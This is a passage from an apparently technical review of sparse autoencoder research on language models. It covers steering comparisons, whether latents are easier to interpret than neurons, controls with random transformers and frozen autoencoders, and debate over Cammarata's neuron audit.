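In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs by relying on these descriptions. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts by topic. A latent that fired often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others got that label. For each site, they kept the 50 best matches among latents that had a measurable effect on the model's output. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting.

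This shows that well-chosen latents can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but it does not quite establish that SAEs match LoRA. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores came from topics known to have a good latent in the SAE. Prompting also did better on the new topics, perhaps because their labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't drop that concept because the SAE has no good latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model and find it more valuable as a check on what a latent represents.

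Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, combined many latents to make a model ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Morise measured how often each latent fired on examples of the desired kind and on other questions, then calculated which combination of latents would bring the model's firing rates closest to the target. On Gemma 2 9B, this method beat prompting for five of the seven kinds.

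Morise's result is the clearest case here of SAEs beating a prompt, but the comparison somewhat favours steering. Morise reported the best result from many steering strengths, a setting that prompts don't have. The method also used at least 10,000 examples of each kind of question. With that much labelled data, difference in means and finetuning would be natural baselines, but the main comparison was with prompting and an earlier SAE method.

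### Whether interpretable latents steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the common assumption that an SAE with more understandable latents also gives better control. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820, all with about 16,000 latents. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and an AxBench steering score.

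The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means that in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and disappeared in the least sparse. It was positive for every design except Gated, where it was −0.20, but with only 18 SAEs per design, that negative value could easily be chance. Noise in both scores tends to weaken the measured correlation, so the true one may be somewhat stronger.

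An easily described latent may have little effect on the output, so Wang and colleagues also looked for latents that change the model's next-token predictions. They amplified one latent at a time, measured the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens before and after, and favoured the latents that changed this average most in either direction. The table compares this method with using all the sampled latents and with an earlier method that selects latents by their effect on the output.

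| Steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Earlier selection method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in next-token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents at least doubled the steering scores. It helped all five SAE designs, and the gains were most consistent for BatchTopK. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. Even with selection, the scores remain well below those of prompting in AxBench.

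In Wang and colleagues' results, an SAE's interpretability score was a poor guide to how much selecting latents improved its steering, with a correlation of about zero (−0.07). They conclude that interpretability no longer matters among the latents that steer best, but they compared it with the percentage gain, not the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable SAEs could still have come out ahead after selection.

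Jørgensen and Hansen found that selecting latents by their effect on the output improved steering only a little once they had labelled the latents well. Some latents that seemed ineffective for steering in the other studies may therefore have been mislabelled.

### Discovering unknown concepts

An SAE's most obvious advantage over a probe is that it trains without labelled examples, but this advantage is small for a known concept. The SAE probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' study used the same labels as the methods they were compared with, and AxBench's latents detected concepts badly until the researchers used labels to choose them. Labels can also be very cheap, since a language model could write all 144 artificial examples that AxBench used for each concept for less than one cent.

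Labels are a real obstacle when nobody knows which concept to label. This is where Peng and colleagues see the best use for SAEs.

Their best-supported example is a study of news headlines led by Movva, who is also one of the lead authors of their paper. The aim was to find out what makes people engage with a headline, and the method had four steps:

1. Turn each headline into a vector with an embedding model, and train an SAE on these vectors.
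2. Select the latents that best predict how much engagement a headline gets.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, for example as "protests" or "economic inequality".
4. Treat each description as a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement, and test it.

Using the latents of an SAE applied to embeddings to generate hypotheses produced more statistically significant ones than asking a language model for ideas, using topic models or looking for common phrases. It also did better than the same procedure applied directly to the embeddings' coordinates. Human raters found the hypotheses from the SAE latents more helpful.

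Because of the last step, the method can work even with imperfect latents. A researcher can have a language model mark every headline that mentions protests, then compare the marks with engagement without using the SAE again. A protest latent that misses a third of those headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still lead the researcher to the right hypothesis. The test can't reveal concepts that the SAE missed altogether, so a list of confirmed hypotheses may still leave out the most important one.

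Peng and colleagues' other main example is about how a language model writes rhymes. Researchers at Anthropic studied a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Using a close relative of SAEs, they found that latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before the model began the second line. The model seemed to be planning its rhyme in advance, and interventions on these latents supported this. The latents needed to be specific, because one that responded to all animals would not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

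The discovery argument would fail if simpler methods found equally good concepts with less work, and Kantamneni and colleagues give two cases where this happened. One involves a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent separated the two groups well but fired mainly on punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often ended in a space. They then ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

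In the other case, a latent for ungrammatical text fired on many sentences labelled grammatical in a well-known dataset. Many of these labels were wrong, and logistic regression found such errors too. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which was trained on the faulty labels. But their overall accuracy was about the same, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences.

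In both cases, the researchers first noticed the problem through an SAE and then showed that a simpler method could have found it. They also concede that a classifier gives a single direction, while an SAE can split the same signal into several concepts. A fairer test would give two teams the same unfamiliar dataset and budget, let only one use SAEs, and count how many of each team's findings held up on new data. The headline study comes closest, but most of the other successes Peng and colleagues cite are single cases.

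Peng and colleagues also accept that some researchers, such as those trying to prevent models from deceiving people, will care more about known concepts. But discovery is useful for safety too. Movva and colleagues applied SAEs to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses, which few people would have thought to test for.

### Where the laboratories stand

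Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind would deprioritize fundamental SAE research for the time being, because of their own results and similar findings elsewhere. The decision was notable because several of them had developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. In December 2025, the team's leader described a broader change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team would no longer aim for a complete understanding of a model and would judge its methods by their performance on measurable safety-related tasks. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's research on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

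Anthropic has continued to work on SAEs. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes a note by members of its fellows programme that calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduces a new variant, turn-averaged SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the probing researchers thought it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of SAEs, but warned against taking this as a sign that current ones work well.

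## The evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons

Even if SAEs don't beat simpler tools at detection or steering, they could still make a model easier to understand. But a model comes with neurons at no extra cost, so an SAE's latents need to be easier to interpret than those. The argument that they are has three premises:

1. Neurons mix unrelated things.
2. Latents score higher than neurons when the same judge scores both in the same way.
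3. The higher score shows that latents are closer to the model's own units.

Researchers can test the first two by reading and scoring latents and neurons. The third needs other evidence, because an interpretable latent doesn't always match something the model uses.

### How often neurons mix unrelated things

The neuron that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is one example from a one-layer model. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They looked for neurons that detect compounds such as "prime factors" and "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that fired on the compound but not on either word when it was paired with a different word. On a wider range of text, the same neurons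 also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

People who read only a neuron's strongest activations can easily miss that it responds to many different phrases. One neuron in Pythia-70M responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases, but in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those examples could mistake it for a detector of those words.

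A model can still get clear information from such neurons by combining them. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each fired on "social security" and on many other things. Summing their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, as the superposition hypothesis would predict.

Some neurons in the middle layers seem to detect a single context, such as French, Go code, or US patent documents. Switching off the French neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed it on other text. Gurnee and colleagues caution that they can't prove such a neuron responds to nothing else, because any search could miss a rare second trigger. The first premise therefore holds for many neurons, especially in the early layers, but perhaps not all.

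### Comparing latents and neurons from the same place

A fair comparison takes latents and neurons from the same site. Cunningham and colleagues ran their main test on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, where they trained SAEs with 1,024 latents. At each layer they scored 150 latents and the same number of directions from each of four alternatives:

- the residual stream's own coordinates
- random directions
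- principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most
- independent components, directions whose values look least like a bell curve

The researchers scored them by simulation, the older test in which a judge predicts activations from a description. GPT-4 wrote each description from five passages with strong activations. GPT-3.5, as the judge, then predicted the activations on five other passages with strong activations and five random ones.

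In the early layers, latents scored far higher than the alternatives. By the fifth of the six layers they scored about the same as independent components, and in the last layer they had almost no lead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers are often best explained by their effect on the output, which the judge was not shown. When the team computed scores from random passages alone, all scores fell, but latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers.

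This test shows little about neurons, because the residual stream's coordinates are not neurons and scored no better than random directions. The researchers also tried SAEs on MLP neurons, with as many latents as neurons, and called the results mixed. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead. The dead latents did not lower the average because the procedure skipped any latent active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 passages.

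Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, made the comparison on a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They randomly chose 100 latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model, and 100 MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus described each one, then used the description to predict its activations on new text. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average, though the paper shows the scores only as charts. Opus also rated from 0 to 3 how well each description fitted the text where the latent or neuron fired, and the latents again scored higher. The researchers inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

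The latents and neurons compared here come from different sites. A latent in the residual stream can draw on many modules, while a neuron belongs to one MLP. This difference probably doesn't explain a large gap between them, because Paulo and colleagues found that on Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream latents scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than MLP latents, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their latents were simply copies of neurons in earlier layers. In a random sample, 82% of latents had no such neuron with a correlation above 0.3. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a latent can be computed entirely from one neuron and still correlate weakly with it. Suppose a latent fires only on the top 1% of a neuron's activations and records how far they exceed the cutoff. If the neuron's activations follow a bell curve, the correlation is only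 about 0.22. Real neurons may have more extreme values, which would raise the figure. The researchers also inspected the best-matching neurons and found that they had almost nothing in common with the latents in meaning, which is more convincing evidence.

Comparisons with neurons depend on where in the MLP the activations are measured. The MLP's second matrix (the down projection) mixes the neurons together, so the coordinates of its output are no more special than those of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits, small sets of units that together account for a behaviour, built from MLP activations (before the down projection) and from MLP outputs (after it). For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs.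 Circuit size is not the same as interpretability, but a comparison that treats output coordinates as neurons probably makes neurons look worse than they are.

### Judging the whole range of activations

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on the neuron activations of a one-layer transformer, so its 4,096 latents and the 512 neurons describe activations from the same site. To avoid relying only on the strongest activations, they divided each latent's or neuron's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them.

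One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 412 such intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric gave up to 14 points, based on:

- Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation
- how specific the interpretation was
- how well the activations fitted it
- how well the next tokens that the latent or neuron promotes fitted it

The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

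The ratings come from one person, who was also an author, and the blinding may have been imperfect. In random passages, latents were inactive on 88% of tokens on average and neurons on 54%, so the rater might have guessed which was which from how often each fired. But only a very strong bias would produce a 12-point gap in the ratings.

One latent, for example, fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens it fired on but only 0.13% of the training tokens. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activations fired on a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. When the researchers checked the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the model, they found only one example in Arabic script in total.

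In a larger simulation test, Claude wrote descriptions of latents and neurons, then used them to predict activations on 60 new passages of nine tokens each. Half of the passages were drawn from across the activation range. Latents again scored significantly higher than neurons.

Claude also used each description to judge which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely to come next. Half of the options were tokens that the latent or neuron strongly promotes, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. This test is useful because it doesn't depend directly on how often a latent or neuron fires.

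*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) confirms that the activation range matters. Neurons matched a transcoder's latents when the test used only the strongest activations, but fell behind when it sampled the whole range.

### Firing frequency and the number of latents

Neurons fire more often than latents, which can make a neuron harder to describe even if it doesn't represent several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on French text and weakly, because of noise, on half of all other tokens. The description "French text" predicts its strong activations but not its weak ones. Setting the weak activations to zero would make the neuron easy to describe. An SAE learns to remove weak activations during training, so a fair test should remove them from neurons too.

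Cunningham and colleagues tested principal and independent components, keeping only as many at each token as the SAE had active latents on average. The difference in sparsity explained no more than a small fraction of the SAE's lead, but they did not repeat the test with neurons.

Rare firing can also lower latents' scores. In an additional analysis, Bricken and colleagues weighted the test tokens to match how common they are in ordinary text. Many latents' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less.

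This happens because false alarms lower the correlation between predicted and actual firing more when firing is rare. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and its description predicts every firing but also gives a false alarm on one token in 1,000, the correlation is only about 0.3. For a neuron that fires on one token in ten, the same rate of false alarms leaves the correlation above 0.99. The clear lead for latents therefore comes from tests that contain far more examples of firing than ordinary text does. Such tests are reasonable for finding out what a latent responds to, but they overstate how well its description would work as a detector.

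Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons at each token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and judged them, using the detection and fuzzing tests described earlier for transcoders. For each latent or neuron, the model was given 100 passages where it fired, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 where it did not. The table gives median scores.

| Model | What the judge scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
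|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on the residual stream, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE on the MLP, 262,000 latents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
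| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 256 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Cutting the number of active neurons from 256 to 32 raised the neurons' scores by at most 0.03, so the weaker activations among the 256 were not the main reason the neurons scored poorly. On Llama, the neurons scored little better than guessing.

The most closely matched comparison is between the top 32 neurons on Gemma and the SAE with 16,000 latents. Each MLP in Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons, and the SAE has about 30 to 70 active latents per token, depending on the layer. If the test used the MLP's activations, the latents and neurons were similar in number and fired at similar rates. The latents still scored 0.11 higher on both tests, which put them about twice as far above guessing as the neurons. But the groups overlapped. On fuzzing, a quarter of the latents scored 0.63 or less and a quarter of the neurons scored 0.70 or more.

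Adding more latents seems to make them only slightly easier to interpret. A wide dictionary can give a rare topic its own latent, and such narrow latents may be easier to describe, but Gemma's SAE with 131,000 latents scored only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the one with 16,000. Cunningham and colleagues also found similar scores across dictionary sizes, including dictionaries with fewer latents than the hidden state has coordinates.

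### How far the comparisons support the second premise

The next table shows which conditions each comparison met. It lists the neurons in Paulo and colleagues' comparison as MLP activations, although their results call them only "neurons".

| Comparison | Same site | Real MLP neurons | Similar number | Similar firing frequency | Whole activation range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, residual stream | Yes | No | Within a factor of two | No | Only in the test with random passages |
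| Cunningham and colleagues, MLP | Yes | Yes | Yes, before dead latents | No | Only in the test with random passages |
| Bricken and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, eight latents per neuron | No | Yes |
| Templeton and colleagues | No | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma, 16,000 latents | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paulo and colleagues, Llama, MLP | Nearly | Probably | No, 18 latents per neuron | No | Yes |

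No comparison clearly meets every condition, but the studies have different weaknesses and still agree that latents score higher on average. Differences in site can't explain the result in the one-layer model, and differences in firing frequency or number can't easily explain the result on Gemma. The second premise is therefore well supported for these models and tests, although the size of the lead is uncertain. The lead ranges from very large in one person's ratings to almost nothing in the last layer of Pythia-70M.

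The result applies to typical working latents. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of their 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired. An average score also ignores whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The neurons are harder to read, but together they contain everything the MLP computes. Replacing their activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept only 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the model's loss.

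The comparisons also used models from 2023 and 2024, and their judges (GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B) all have much stronger successors. A weak judge may underrate neurons more than latents. Bricken and colleagues told Claude to keep its descriptions brief, but a neuron that responds to four unrelated things needs a description with four parts. A stronger model might find all four and predict the neuron's firing accurately, which would raise the neuron's score even though it still responded to unrelated things.

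By 2024, better descriptions of latents no longer improved scores much. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.75 or 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.70 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They did not report the same test for neurons, which may have more to gain from better descriptions.

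## Whether the advantage over neurons survives stricter controls

The third premise was that latents score higher than neurons because they are closer to the model's own units. Researchers can test this by applying an SAE to a transformer that has learned nothing, so there are no learned units to find, or by making half of the SAE random, which limits its ability to find them. If latents still score well in either test, a high score alone is not evidence that a latent is one of the model's own units.

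### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for altered versions of each model.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
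| Re-randomised | Replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained vectors for input and output tokens |
| Untrained | Used the model's weights from before the first training step |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave a token a new random starting vector each time it appeared |

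Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE and then performed the fuzzing test described earlier. The control scored near chance. The three random transformers scored much closer to the trained one than to the control, and in the largest model their scores overlapped with the trained model's. Explained variance was also broadly similar between the random and trained transformers. The gap in fuzzing scores was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

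A random transformer can't have learned what sarcasm is, but it does treat tokens consistently. The word "dog" always enters with the same starting vector, and the random layers add to that vector without erasing it. An SAE can give the vector its own latent, and "fires on the word dog" is then an accurate description. This consistency is probably a large part of the explanation, because the control removes it. Heap and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism. Random layers might preserve sparse structure already in the text or add some of their own.

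The researchers did find a difference between trained and random transformers in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They measured this spread with entropy, which is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In trained transformers, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. In random transformers, it was generally lower and didn't show this change. However, the control also had high entropy, and its latents were close to meaningless, so high entropy doesn't prove that a latent represents an abstract concept.

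An average interpretability score therefore covers both latents for particular tokens, which an SAE can find in almost any transformer, and latents that depend on what the model learned. The lead over neurons could come partly from the token latents. One could measure how much by also scoring the neurons of the random transformers. If latents beat neurons by the same margin in those transformers, the lead would not be evidence about learned units.

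Other tests separate trained from random transformers better. Heap and colleagues point out that SAEs on chess-playing transformers found much more of the game's structure when the transformer was trained than when it was random. They think language may differ because its concepts are rare, while chess concepts need not be. The results probably also differ because a knight's position depends on a series of moves, so a latent that detects a single token can't represent it.

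### Freezing half of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained transformer and restricted the SAE. In addition to their experiment on artificial data, they trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents for each dimension of the hidden state. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every decoder column keeps its random starting direction, and the encoder has to learn when to use it.
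- With a frozen encoder, every encoder row keeps its random starting direction, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

In the paper's headline figures, restricted SAEs score 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary ones on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test described earlier). The restricted SAEs' scores come from different variants, with the 0.69 from a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from a soft-frozen one. The table reports averages over three runs of BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

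| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No restricted version matched the fully trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on probing but did badly on reconstruction and editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing but not on probing. Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences for significance across both models, using BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are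 equal.

Still, some of the gaps are very small, considering that the comparison is with random directions. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is below the 0.035 that Chanin's audit found necessary for a reliable difference on this probing test.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A column of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a perpendicular component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the allowed range of any column, which makes a close match very unlikely but still allows partial alignment.

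At 0.95, one of the stricter limits tested, the sideways part can be no longer than 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and one-latent probing to 0.64. So most of the editing score remains even when the decoder can learn very little.

Automated interpretability and probing depend only on the encoder, which is why Chanin could shuffle an SAE's decoder without lowering either score. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so its good scores on these two tests are not very surprising. Freezing the encoder hurt interpretability much more, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. An SAE therefore has to learn when its latents should fire if most of them are to be easy to describe. But latents can be easy to describe even when their decoder directions are close to random, so a good description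 is no evidence that the model uses the direction.

Probing has another weakness. The researcher picks the best latent out of tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues note that in such a large dictionary some latents will match a concept by chance.

Editing depends on the decoder, but the test trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from one token to another. The mask can therefore combine many latents into a successful edit, even if none of them represents the fact by itself. At layer 19 of Gemma, the versions scored almost the same on editing, with 0.51 for the ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.49 to 0.51 for the restricted ones.

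Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also rely heavily on their random starting directions. After 5% of training, most of one JumpReLU SAE's decoder columns had hardly moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They hypothesize that the encoder may mainly be learning to choose well from a large random dictionary.

They describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design show that it clearly beats the frozen versions. By that standard, the interpretability scores in the previous section don't support the third premise. Latents may still be closer to the model's own units than neurons are, but showing this requires a different kind of evidence, such as the deletion experiment that found spelling information in the latent for "short".

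### Circuits made of neurons

The first premise, that neurons mix unrelated things, is the usual reason for training an SAE. If neurons are poor units, explaining a behaviour should take many more neurons than latents. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is", and the difference between the two logits measures its performance.

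To test a circuit, the researchers keep the activations of its units and set all the others to their averages over the dataset. If m is the difference in logits, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. If the full model's difference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and the difference with nothing is 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also do the reverse and set only the circuit's units to their averages. The same ratio should then be close to 0, because otherwise the circuit has left out units that can do the job without it. They call this second measure completeness.

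Circuits of MLP activations were far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The remaining gap came from how the units were chosen. The usual method, integrated gradients, changes a unit's activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in another, and averages the gradients along the way. This is slow and can be imprecise. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the given sentence and needs only one backward pass. They used the approximation only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

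With RelP, about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is as sparse as the circuits made from SAEs on MLP outputs. The result also held when the method used only the original sentences, without the changed versions. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

But the neurons in a sparse circuit may not be interpretable. Every test sentence follows one of four simple templates, and none of the templates contain Korean, so a neuron that fires on both plural subjects and Korean text would serve this circuit as well as one that fires only on plural subjects. The experiment shows that a small number of neurons account for the model's behavior on these sentences. This is good evidence that they are units the model uses, which interpretability scores can't provide, but a person might still be unable to describe them.

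In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues examined what the neurons represent by asking the instruction-tuned model to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions.

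These 23 neurons are convincing, but they are less than a tenth of the circuit. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons add to the problem, since reaching a faithfulness of 80% on subject-verb agreement took about 100,000 of them.

### Cammarata's audit

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the first premise. Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models can be understood as they are, and that researchers were wrong to see superposition in the best-known polysemantic neurons.

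Cammarata counts neuron poles instead of neurons. In many recent transformers, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and both the gate and the up value are computed from the hidden state. Because the up value can be negative, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, which adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. We call each sign of the activation a pole.

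In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that detects France in one direction and football in the other has two unrelated jobs, but it counts as two poles with one job each.

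Cammarata's main explanation for neurons that seem polysemantic is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call the mixture arbitrary.

In other cases, the problem was in the researcher's tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes another example, a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on Bengali. Once decoded or translated, the addresses and the Bengali also contained words with "pr".

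The essay also reinterprets a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped to make the neuron famous, now thinks that it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The neuron also fires on the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains, while round shapes inhibit it. These extra cases matter because a description invented to cover only cats and cars would probably not have predicted them.

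Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

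### How loose the criterion is

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Cammarata that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Whether the "do it yourself" neuron counts as clean depends on the definition. Someone who accepts a history of related steps as one function will count it as clean, while someone who wants a description that covers all its current uses may count a spelling pattern and a phrase as two.

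Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices, including how much weight to give weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with Trump. Cammarata included a single figure partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one. He warns against treating it as precise.

Given enough time, a person or language model can also find a common theme in almost any two things after the fact. One useful control would be to mix in false neurons, each made by combining examples from two unrelated real ones. An auditor who doesn't know which neurons are false would then judge them all, to measure how often the false ones still seem to have one main function. Another control is to test each description on text that wasn't used to write it.

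Nanda also worries that a researcher may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could have an entirely different role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Better descriptions may not remove this second worry.

### Tests on new text and other models

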